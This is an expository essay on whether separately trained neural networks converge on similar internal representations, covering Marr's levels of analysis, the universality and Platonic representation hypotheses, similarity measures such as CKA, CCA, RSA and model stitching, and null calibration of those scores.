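# Representational convergence across neural networks as evidence that tasks determine solutions

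## What it would mean for a task to determine a solution

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to develop similar internal activity. In the simplest case, two networks start from different random numbers and learn the same task, and they become similar even though nothing in the training procedure compares them. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early study of this case. Li and colleagues trained four networks of the same design to name the objects in photographs, changing only the random starting point. Each network's first-choice label was correct for between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation photographs. The networks could have reached these similar scores by sorting pictures in unrelated ways, but many units in one network had a near-perfect counterpart in another, while some had none.

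One explanation for this convergence is that the task has few good solutions. If there are only a few good ways to tell a terrier from a tabby in a photograph, networks that learn to do it well will tend to find the same ones, even if they start from different random weights. Some researchers extend this to capable systems in general, claiming that what such a system computes depends more on the task than on how the system is built. Whether the evidence supports that claim depends on what one means by "task" and "computation", and both terms are ambiguous.

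A neural network is a calculation done in *layers*. The first layer takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for each possible label. Within a layer, each *unit* multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The *architecture* is the number of layers and how they connect. A *training run* starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps that improve the outputs on a set of examples. Another run from different random weights produces a second network. A *modality* is a type of input, such as images, text or sound.

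The term *representation* causes the most trouble. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}^n$, which assigns a list of $n$ numbers to every input in some domain $\mathcal{X}$. In practice, researchers show the network a photograph and record how active each unit in a chosen layer is. A layer of 4,096 units gives every photograph a position in a 4,096-dimensional space, where photographs that produce similar activity lie close together. This definition does not imply that the network understands the photograph or that the numbers mean anything to a person.

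### Four things that may converge

Two networks can be similar in their *behaviour* (the output each gives for a given input), their representations, their *algorithm* (the step-by-step procedure that turns input into output) or their weights. People who write that networks "converge" may mean any of these, and similarity of one kind does not guarantee similarity of another.

Weights are the easiest to separate from the rest. Li and colleagues point out that shuffling the units within a layer, and rearranging the outgoing weights to match, gives an equivalent network. The first layer of their networks had 96 units, so that layer alone has 96! equivalent orderings, a number with 150 digits. We therefore shouldn't expect two training runs to have identical weights, and should compare them after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. Huh and colleagues point to a good deal of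 evidence that networks of the same architecture often do agree after this reordering.

Networks can also have similar representations while behaving differently. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) compares small networks that keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The successful networks diverged more in their actions, but their representations were more similar than those of the others. A network that pushes left, right, left, right takes the opposite action at every step from one that pushes right, left, right, left, but on average both may keep the pole up equally well.

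The reverse case, in which systems produce the same outputs but work differently inside, matters most for the argument about tasks. The standard vocabulary for it comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that fully understanding an information-processing device takes three levels of description. The *computational* level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations it uses for its input and output, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. His example was a supermarket cash register. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together, these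 rules define addition and no other operation. They don't determine whether the register uses decimal or binary digits, or the order in which it adds them, and a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as a machine made of transistors.

The four kinds of agreement fall on the three levels like this:

| What may converge | Level | In the cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Computational | The total on the bill |
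| Representation | Algorithmic | Decimal or binary digits |
| Algorithm | Algorithmic | Adding from the right and carrying |
| Weights | Implementation | Gears or transistors |

The fit is slightly inexact at the computational and implementation levels. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise equates the computational level with the input-output mapping, but that level also includes the "why", the argument that leads from the shoppers' rules to addition, and no record of outputs contains that argument. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists *circuits* under implementation. A circuit is a group of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. As a particular set of units, it belongs under implementation, but the computation it carries out is part of the algorithm, and two networks may share that part while building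 it out of different units.

Describing a network at the middle level also takes work. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that one can trivially call a trained network's activations its representations and its layer-by-layer arithmetic its algorithm. To learn anything from this, one has to interpret the network by finding out what property of the input the activations represent and what procedure the arithmetic carries out. Researchers can measure how similar two representations are without interpreting them, which probably helps explain why far more of the evidence for convergence concerns representations than algorithms.

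### A test with two halves

In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) held that the problem determines the nature of the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio published two algorithms for matching the left eye's image to the right eye's, and one computational theory covered both. It took experiments on human perception to persuade Marr that the brain uses something roughly like the later algorithm rather than the earlier one. Philosophers call it multiple realizability when different mechanisms can carry out the same function. Anyone who infers from convergence that the problem also determines the representation or the algorithm is claiming more than Marr did.

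A property of a solution is *task-determined* if it is fixed by the task, including the range of inputs on which the task arises. Such a property should show constancy, meaning that it stays the same when the architecture, starting weights and training method change but the task does not. It should also show contrast, meaning that it changes when only the task changes. The experiment by Li and colleagues tests a small part of constancy, because its four networks differed only in their starting weights.

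Two systems that both add correctly agree on every sum because the task determines the answers, so matching behaviour is almost guaranteed. The claim that a task determines a solution becomes interesting only when it concerns how the systems compute those answers internally.

People tend to overlook contrast, the requirement that a different task lead to a different solution. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units that respond to curved lines in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, image classifiers with markedly different architectures. This supports constancy, but they also found such low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled objects. The features remained even though the task had changed from recognizing objects to recognizing places. Ordinary photographs are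 full of edges and curves whatever the task, so the inputs may determine these features, with the task having little influence.

One could fairly reply that both networks had the same task, classifying photographs. But we have to describe the task before making the comparison, because if we can broaden the description after seeing the result, each time a feature survives a change, no feature can fail the contrast half.

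Animal vision suggests how representations might differ when tasks differ. Marr thought it inconceivable that all seeing animals use the same representations, because they use vision for such different purposes. By his account, a housefly's visual system does little more than detect looming surfaces, which triggers landing, and measure the direction and angular velocity of small patches moving against their background. The fly very probably has no representation of a surface as such, whereas human vision recovers the shapes of objects and their arrangement in space. Flies and people live in the same physical world, but their representations differ as their needs do. The comparison is imperfect because flies and people also differ in eyes, brains and ancestry, and a clean test would change the task while keeping these fixed.

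### Task, training data and training objective

Claims about what "the task" determines often conflate three things. The *task* is the desired mapping over some range of inputs, such as from a photograph to the name of the object in it. The *training data* are the finite set of examples used to represent that mapping. The *training objective* is the quantity that training is meant to minimize or maximize, such as the average error in predicting the next word of a text.

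In an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, which Ku and colleagues describe, a model's behaviour followed its training objective and data where these diverged from the task. The researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30. But the model had trained mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), an objective that favours probable text, and people presumably write the number 30 more often than 29. The same pattern appeared with a simple cipher. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was a likely one, and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words.

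One could say that predicting text was the model's real task and that counting was only something people later asked it to do. Ku and colleagues more or less take this view. They start their computational-level analysis from the training objective, reasoning that humans wrote it down explicitly and so understand it well. This usage is fine, but it changes what convergence would show. If "task" means objective plus data, then two companies that train on much the same web text with much the same objective should get similar networks, even if counting, translation and chess each have a hundred different solutions. Their similarity would be evidence about the training recipe. To learn whether counting itself constrains the solution, one would have to look at systems that learned to count in different ways from different examples.

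### Where the idea came from

Li and colleagues were the first in this literature to name the phenomenon, which they called *convergent learning*. They meant that several networks learn largely the same features, either unit for unit or, more loosely, with groups of units in each network spanning similar low-dimensional spaces.

Olah and colleagues turned this into a general claim, now known as the *universality hypothesis*, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, in the simplest case one unit, that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. They presented the claim as speculation and called their evidence anecdotal. They were also wary of the earlier evidence from correlated units, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector will be active on many of the same photographs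 even though they are different features.

Later work divides the hypothesis into strong and weak forms, but defines them differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines *strong universality* as the claim that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. *Weak universality* is the claim only that networks settle on analogous solutions that follow common principles, while the features and circuits that implement them vary with the random initialization, architecture and other settings. Bereska and Gavves judged that the evidence from circuit analysis favoured the weak form and did not support the strong one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the weak form is the claim that algorithms recur, and the strong form is the claim that representations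 do. Both schemes classify two networks that run the same algorithm over different representations as weakly convergent. Two networks with closely matching representations but different circuits would count as strongly convergent under the second scheme but not the first.

The boldest statement is the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and texts as the shadows and the events that produced them as the things outside. The hypothesis combines two claims. The first, which Bansal and colleagues had earlier called the "Anna Karenina scenario", is that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way. The second is that this shared representation captures the statistics of the events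 behind the data. The first could be true without the second if all the networks shared the same distortion.

Barez and colleagues summarise the Platonic hypothesis as convergence on a canonical form that the task determines, which fits the original poorly. Huh and colleagues expect convergence between networks with different objectives, such as a language model and an image model, which is close to predicting that the contrast half of the test will fail. On their account, the world determines the representation, and the task matters because a system that must do many things well needs a good model of the world. They accept that this may not hold for narrow systems, and that a predictor of protein structures and a program that keeps a car in its lane might share very little.

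### What hangs on the answer

The question matters most immediately to interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks. It can take them months to understand a handful of circuits in one model. If strong universality holds, that work carries over to other models, and Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could fill in once and consult for each new model. If universality is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. If only the weak form holds, researchers would know what kind of solution to look for but would still have to find its parts in each model. Barez and colleagues warn that in that case even a complete understanding of one model might not generalise to the next.

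We might also be able to predict what a system will compute before anyone builds it, using only the problem it must solve. Marr argued for starting with the problem when he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The shapes of feathers and wings make sense only after we understand aerodynamics. This approach has already had modest success in predicting behaviour. McCoy and colleagues derived GPT-4's preference for probable answers from an analysis of next-token prediction, and tests supported this. Predicting representations and algorithms in the same way requires the problem to constrain them too, at what Marr treated as the middle level of analysis.

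Whether a task determines a solution matters even to someone interested only in how networks behave. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. Two systems that score equally on every available test may therefore behave quite differently on an input unlike any in those tests, unless the task has also made them alike internally.

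## How similarity between networks is measured

To compare two networks' representations, researchers record the activations of one layer in each network on the same inputs, then compute a number called an *alignment score*. The term is unrelated to aligning AI with human aims. The activations form two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. If one network takes images and the other takes text, a photograph's row in $X$ corresponds to its caption's row in $Y$. Below, $n$ is the number of inputs and $d$ is the layer's *width*, or number of units. Researchers usually subtract each column's average before computing the score, so that only differences between inputs count.

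Comparing column 1 of $X$ with column 1 of $Y$, and so on, doesn't work because the numbering of units is arbitrary, as Li and colleagues pointed out, and the two layers may have different numbers of units. One network may also use several units to represent a property that the other represents with a single unit.

### Choosing which differences to ignore

The next layer of a network uses only weighted sums of the columns of $X$, which we can write as $XW$. If we replace $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, the product stays the same. The matrix $A$ might reorder the columns, rotate the space, or stretch some directions and shrink others. Since the network's output doesn't change, one could argue that the alignment score shouldn't either.

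Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, gave two reasons against using a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps. One is a theorem about sample size. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, then, barring coincidences such as duplicate rows, some invertible linear map turns its table of activations into any other table of the same size. The measure therefore gives all such layers the same score. With 1,000 photographs and 4,096 units, for example, a trained network and random noise would score the same.

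Their other reason is that scale carries information. Suppose one network responds very differently to animals and vehicles but only slightly differently to terriers and spaniels, while another does the reverse. A linear map can turn one representation into the other, even though the two differ in which photographs are close together. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different random weights tend to share their directions of largest variation, and a measure that ignores stretching misses this similarity. They recommended ignoring only rotations (which here include reflections and reorderings of the units) and uniform scaling, because these preserve the relative distances between inputs.

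Choosing a measure means deciding what counts as the same representation. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, note that widely used measures disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

### The main measures

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two networks' full tables of similarities between inputs. The dot product of two rows of $X$ (multiply them number by number and add up) says how similar the network's responses to those two inputs are. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds this figure for every pair of inputs, and $YY^\top$ holds it for the other network. Linear CKA is

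$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add the products", and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If you read each similarity table as a long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025). It equals 1 when the tables are proportional, and 0 when no unit in one network correlates with any unit in the other. Other versions replace the dot product with a different *kernel*, a rule for scoring how similar two inputs are. With the RBF kernel, similarity falls as distance grows, and a narrow one makes the score depend almost entirely on pairs that are very close together.

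*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) works on directions instead of pairs of inputs. One finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly across the inputs, then the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the narrower layer runs out of directions. If the correlations are $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_p$, where $p$ is the width of the narrower layer, a common summary is the mean square:

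$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2 .$$

This equals 1 when the narrower layer is a linear function of the wider one, and it doesn't change under any invertible linear map.

CKA and CCA look unrelated, but Kornblith and colleagues showed that they differ only in a set of weights. Break each table into *principal components*, the directions along which activity varies, ordered from most variation to least. Let $u_X^i$ be the pattern across inputs along the $i$th component of $X$, and $\lambda_X^i$ its share of the variation (the squared singular value). Then

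$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2,\qquad
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}} .$$

CCA counts every component equally, including tiny ones that may be noise. In CKA, a component with ten times the variation in both networks counts a hundred times as much. Two variants of CCA fall in between. *SVCCA* drops the smallest components before running CCA. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), for instance, keeps only the top ten. *PWCCA* keeps every component but gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original activity.

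Neuroscientists already had a way of comparing brain areas, people and species whose neurons they couldn't match up. In *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), one computes a distance $\delta$ between every pair of inputs in each system, and then the rank correlation between the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S\big(\{\delta(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{\delta(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\big).$$

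The RSA score is 1 when both systems rank all the pairs of inputs in the same order, from most alike to least alike. RSA is closely related to CKA, and *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to one form of RSA under certain conditions.

The *orthogonal Procrustes distance* is the most literal comparison of shape. Rotate one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measure what is left over:

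$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_* .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. If both tables are first scaled to the same overall size, with $\|X\|_F=\|Y\|_F=1$, this quantity runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that Procrustes depends on the sum of the singular values and CKA on the sum of their squares, so large components dominate Procrustes less. It also proves that a linear CKA near 1 guarantees both a good Procrustes fit and that linear regression can predict one network's activity from the other's. But good prediction by regression doesn't guarantee a high CKA, since regression can stretch some directions and shrink others.

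All of these scores use the whole cloud of inputs. The *mutual k-nearest-neighbour score*, which Huh and colleagues used for their main results, uses only each input's immediate surroundings. Let $N_X(i)$ be the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first network, and $N_Y(i)$ the same for the second. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

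How far away the neighbours are makes no difference, and neither does the arrangement of everything else.

| Measure | What a perfect score requires | Changes that don't affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Proportional tables of dot products | Rotation, uniform scaling |
| CCA | The narrower layer is a linear function of the wider | Any invertible linear map |
| RSA | The same ordering of all pairs by distance | Anything that preserves that ordering |
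| Procrustes | The same shape after rotation | Rotation, and uniform scaling if the tables are first brought to one size |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour | The same $k$ neighbours for every input | Anything that preserves those neighbour sets |

### Five inputs on a line

A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Two networks have a single unit each, so each network places every input at a point on a line. The first puts inputs a, b, c, d and e at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 8. The second swaps b and c, putting the five inputs at 0, 3, 1, 7 and 8.

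| Input | Nearest, first network | Nearest, second network | Two nearest, first network | Two nearest, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | b, c | b, c |
| b | a | c | a, c | a, c |
| c | b | a | a, b | a, b |
| d | e | e | c, e | b, e |
| e | d | d | c, d | b, d |

With $k=1$, the networks agree on the nearest neighbour of only d and e, so the score is 2/5 = 0.4. With $k=2$, they agree on both neighbours of a, b and c and on one of the two neighbours of d and e, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/5 = 0.8. Each input has four possible neighbours, so random choices would match a quarter of the time with $k=1$ and half the time with $k=2$. As a share of the possible gain over chance, the scores are 0.2 and 0.6. Both networks group a, b and c together and d and e together, but they arrange a, b and c differently within their group.

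On the same five points, linear CKA is 0.85 (the squared correlation, since each network has one unit) and RSA is 0.80. So two networks can have a CKA of 0.85 even if most inputs have a different nearest neighbour in each.

### Stitching

All the scores so far describe how points are arranged, and none of them involves running the rest of the network. *Model stitching*, which Huh and colleagues describe from work by Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015, does. Cut network $f$ after layer $k$, cut network $g$ at the same depth, and join the front of $f$ to the back of $g$ through a simple map $h$, usually a linear map plus a constant:

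$$F(x)=g_{>k}\big(h(f_{\le k}(x))\big).$$

Here $f_{\le k}$ is the part of $f$ up to the cut, and $g_{>k}$ is the part of $g$ after it. One freezes both networks, trains $h$, and tests the hybrid $F$ on the task. If $F$ does nearly as well as $g$, then $f$'s representation contains the information $g$'s later layers use, in a form that $h$ can convert.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares two ways to train $h$. Task loss matching adjusts $h$ until the hybrid does well on the task, while direct matching adjusts it until its output resembles $g$'s own activity at that layer. The two methods can give different results because $g$'s later layers may work well on activity that looks little like what they normally receive.

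Stitching has the advantage of producing an accuracy, which is easy to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that CKA values lack this intuitive meaning. But a stitching result depends on how flexible $h$ is, since a powerful enough $h$ could do part of the task itself. It also depends on direction, since the front of $f$ may work with the back of $g$ when the reverse combination fails. A hybrid can also work for reasons other than a shared representation.

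### How width and depth inflate scores

Most of these measures give a nonzero score to two tables of pure noise, when the score should presumably be zero. The size of the error depends on the size of the network, which is a problem for any claim that bigger networks are more alike. This size-dependent error is the main finding of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

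CKA can be high for very wide layers whatever the networks do. When a layer has far more units than there are inputs, random responses to different inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. Each network's similarity table then has large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small numbers everywhere else, so the two tables look alike.

Gröger and colleagues quantify the CKA score that unrelated networks get by chance. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are independent and each unit has variance 1, the expected sum of squared covariances between the two networks' units is $d_xd_y/(n-1)$, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the two widths. Dividing by the normalizing terms in CKA leaves a baseline of order $d/n$. For Gaussian noise of equal width $d$, the baseline is roughly $d/(n+d)$. So with $n = 1{,}024$ inputs, two unrelated layers of 1,024 units score about 0.5, and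 two unrelated layers of 4,096 units score about 0.8.

CKA can also be inflated when the networks do share some structure. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of noisy representations with a shared signal, so that the true CKA is $\rho^2$ for a chosen $\rho$ below 1. At a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the value of $\rho$. A true CKA of 0.25 could therefore look like near-perfect agreement.

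The neighbour score has a much smaller baseline. With $n$ inputs and two unrelated networks, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one network has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of also being a neighbour in the other, so the expected overlap is this same fraction. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is just under 0.01, regardless of width. The Procrustes baseline depends on width, as CKA's does, while RSA's stays near zero because RSA is a correlation between two lists of distances. The mean CCA baseline peaks when the width is close to the number of inputs and then declines.

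Depth inflates similarity scores through selection. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers commonly compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two networks of 24 layers have 576 pairs, and the highest of 576 chance scores will exceed a typical one. Gröger and colleagues prove that if chance scores have mean $\mu$ and a spread of at most $\sigma$ (meaning that high values become rare as fast as in a bell curve), the expected best of $M$ pairs is at most $\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$ for a constant $C$. This bound grows slowly, so going from 2 layers to 128 in each network multiplies the number of pairs by 4,096 but the last term by less than three. Still, the bias always favours deeper networks, which also tend to be wider, so the errors from depth and width compound.

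### Null calibration

Their remedy, *null calibration*, is to measure what chance would give for these particular networks and inputs, and to rescale the score accordingly. For a single pair of layers it goes like this:

1. Compute the score $s_{\mathrm{obs}}$ with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each photograph in one table faces a random photograph in the other, and compute the score again. Do this $K$ times, for instance 200.
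3. Put the observed score and the $K$ shuffled ones in ascending order and take the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 191st of 201.
4. Rescale, so that anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right).$$

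With a threshold of 0.5, a raw CKA of 0.6 thus becomes 0.2. The procedure also gives a p-value of $(1 + m)/(K + 1)$, where $m$ is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one.

Shuffling addresses the width problem because it destroys only the pairing, leaving each network's width and arrangement of points unchanged. A shuffle moves the rows and columns of the similarity table together, so the large diagonal entries stay on the diagonal and the threshold accounts for the agreement they produce.

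If a researcher reports the highest score among many layer pairs, the shuffled scores must go through the same selection. The researcher applies the same random shuffle to every layer of the second network, recomputes the score for every layer pair, and keeps only the maximum. Repeating this with new shuffles gives the distribution of maximum scores expected by chance, which is used to set the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough, because this still selects the luckiest of many results. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this in simulation.

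The researchers tested the procedure on artificial data with known answers. To test the effect of width, they drew unrelated tables from Gaussian and heavier-tailed distributions, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. Raw scores rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, $d/n$, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. False alarms occurred in at most 5 per cent of cases, as intended, and when the researchers added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. To test the effect of depth, they built pairs of noise "networks" with 2 to 128 layers per network. The raw maximum of CKA rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated maximum did not. CKA also has analytical corrections for the width problem. Calibration closely matched one of them, a debiased CKA by Murphy and colleagues, which is reassuring because the two methods work differently.

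The five-point example allows only 120 pairings, so we can calibrate its scores by checking every one. Of these, 44 give a neighbour score of at least 0.4 with $k=1$, and 16 give at least 0.8 with $k=2$. Five inputs are too few to distinguish either score from chance at a 5 per cent threshold, so both calibrated scores are zero.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the inputs are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If the photographs come in groups, such as several frames from each of a few films, the shuffles must preserve those groups. Calibration also does not measure how similar two networks are in absolute terms. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity has no ground-truth scale and claim only to show whether there is evidence of agreement beyond chance.

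### Tests of the measures themselves

A measure calibrated for chance may still respond to the wrong things. Researchers can test for this using pairs of representations for which they have good reason to expect a particular result. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random weights, then checked whether each layer's best match in another network was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression, 11.1 per cent for PWCCA, and 1.4 and 10.6 per cent for two versions of plain CCA. The measures differed much less on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and all of them identified matching layers more often than chance.

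A measure does well on this test by finding similarity. Ding and colleagues also tested whether measures detect damage. They deleted the principal components of the last layer of BERT, a language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. To track what was lost, they trained a simple classifier to judge the sentiment of sentences from the remaining components. They counted the damage as detected once the measured distance between the damaged and intact layers exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different random weights.

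| Measure | Components deleted before it noticed | Classifier's accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did worst because it gives small components almost no weight, even when they carry information that a classifier can use. PWCCA did best here but had the opposite problem of being too sensitive. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random starts as further apart than the seventh layer is from any other layer of its own network.

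Ding and colleagues then checked how well each measure's distances tracked differences in performance, using 30,480 examples. Procrustes did consistently well. But for one group of models, no measure did statistically better than chance at tracking differences in performance on data unlike the training data. The 2023 survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes further tests in which no measure consistently beat the others.

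A CKA score can also be changed a lot while the network's behaviour stays substantially the same, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed for some cases in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning*. According to the survey, they could choose the CKA scores between several layers in advance and then modify the layers to produce them. In the five-point example, moving only input e from 8 to 100 in both networks raises CKA from 0.85 to 0.999, although b and c are still the wrong way round and the neighbour score for $k=1$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

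A high calibrated score therefore supports only the claim that, on these inputs, the two layers agree more than chance would explain, in the respect that the measure captures. It doesn't explain why they agree. Two networks that responded only to a photograph's brightness would easily pass null calibration, because shuffling the photographs would destroy their agreement. The score is also computed only from the layers' activity, so it doesn't show what procedure produced that activity or what later layers do with it. Two layers can also hold the same information and still get a low CKA score if one is a stretched version of the other.

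## Convergence across training runs and architectures

Researchers can give two networks the same kind of input and vary only the starting weights, the architecture or the training objective. One network's early layers can often replace the other's, but most individual units have no close counterpart. Whether this counts as convergence depends on whether one expects the networks to match in whole layers or in individual units.

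### Whole layers

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, using image classifiers trained on objects from ImageNet and scenes from Places. Huh and colleagues report that a hybrid of the two classifiers still performed well, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) describe Lenc and Vedaldi's finding more narrowly, as compatibility between certain early layers. That result is less surprising, since both datasets contain many edges and curves.

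Bansal and colleagues ran a fuller test with ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They used a linear map to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, then measured the *stitching penalty*, which is the hybrid's error minus the error of the network that supplied the later layers. The penalty was at most 3 per cent between networks with different starting weights, and at most 5 per cent between networks that had learned from labels and *self-supervised* ones, which learn from the images alone. The penalty was high when the first network was untrained, especially when the networks were joined at a late layer, so the linear map wasn't simply learning the task by itself.

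Some hybrids outperformed the network that supplied their later layers when their earlier layers came from a network with more training data, wider layers or a longer training run. This would be hard to explain if the two networks worked in unrelated ways, because the weaker network's later layers had never received the stronger network's activity.

The self-supervised result shows constancy, since the representation stayed largely the same when the training objective changed. But self-supervised networks don't have to name objects. If naming objects is the task, then the representation also stayed largely the same when the task changed, and the contrast half of the test fails. The joined networks also had the same architecture and learned from the same collection of photographs, and either could account for the agreement.

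Linear CKA gave much less consistent results for these comparisons. For networks that differed only in their starting weights, it varied with the architecture and could be as low as 0. Between supervised and self-supervised networks, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Bansal and colleagues explain how CKA and stitching can disagree. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers CKA, because CKA compares everything in the representation, including what no later layer uses. A stitching map can give the new units zero weight, so the hybrid works as well as before.

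Bansal and colleagues prefer stitching partly because its results fit the intuition that good networks learn similar representations. That is a weak reason when this intuition is what is being tested. A better reason is that stitching produces an error rate, which is easier to interpret.

The low CKA scores are consistent with the results of Kornblith and colleagues, who used CKA to match layers across networks almost perfectly. A layer passes that test if it resembles the corresponding layer more than it resembles any other, even if the resemblance is modest. In 2020 Mehrer and colleagues found marked differences between the representations of networks that differed only in their starting weights. This finding is compatible with successful stitching, because the linear map can undo differences in stretching.

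The broadest survey of whole representations is by Huh and colleagues, who compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. They scored the similarity of each pair of models by how many nearest neighbours their representations share on photographs from Places-365. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a varied set of image tasks, and averaged the similarity scores within each group. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

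Chance agreement in wide layers can't explain this trend, because the chance level of the neighbour score doesn't depend on width. But the comparison surveys existing models and doesn't separate competence from what usually comes with it, such as size and the amount of training data. Some of the models also have random weights, so they have no learned structure to share. Part of the trend may therefore be the difference between models that have learned something about photographs and models that have learned very little. That part wouldn't show whether excellent models are more alike than good ones.

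### Single units

Li and colleagues looked for agreement at a finer level. They correlated each unit's activity in one network with that of every unit in the same layer of another, over the ImageNet validation photographs. They then counted the units whose best correlation did not exceed 0.5:

| Layer | Units with no counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| First | 17% |
| Second | 37% |
| Third | 63% |
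| Fourth | 92% |
| Fifth | 75% |

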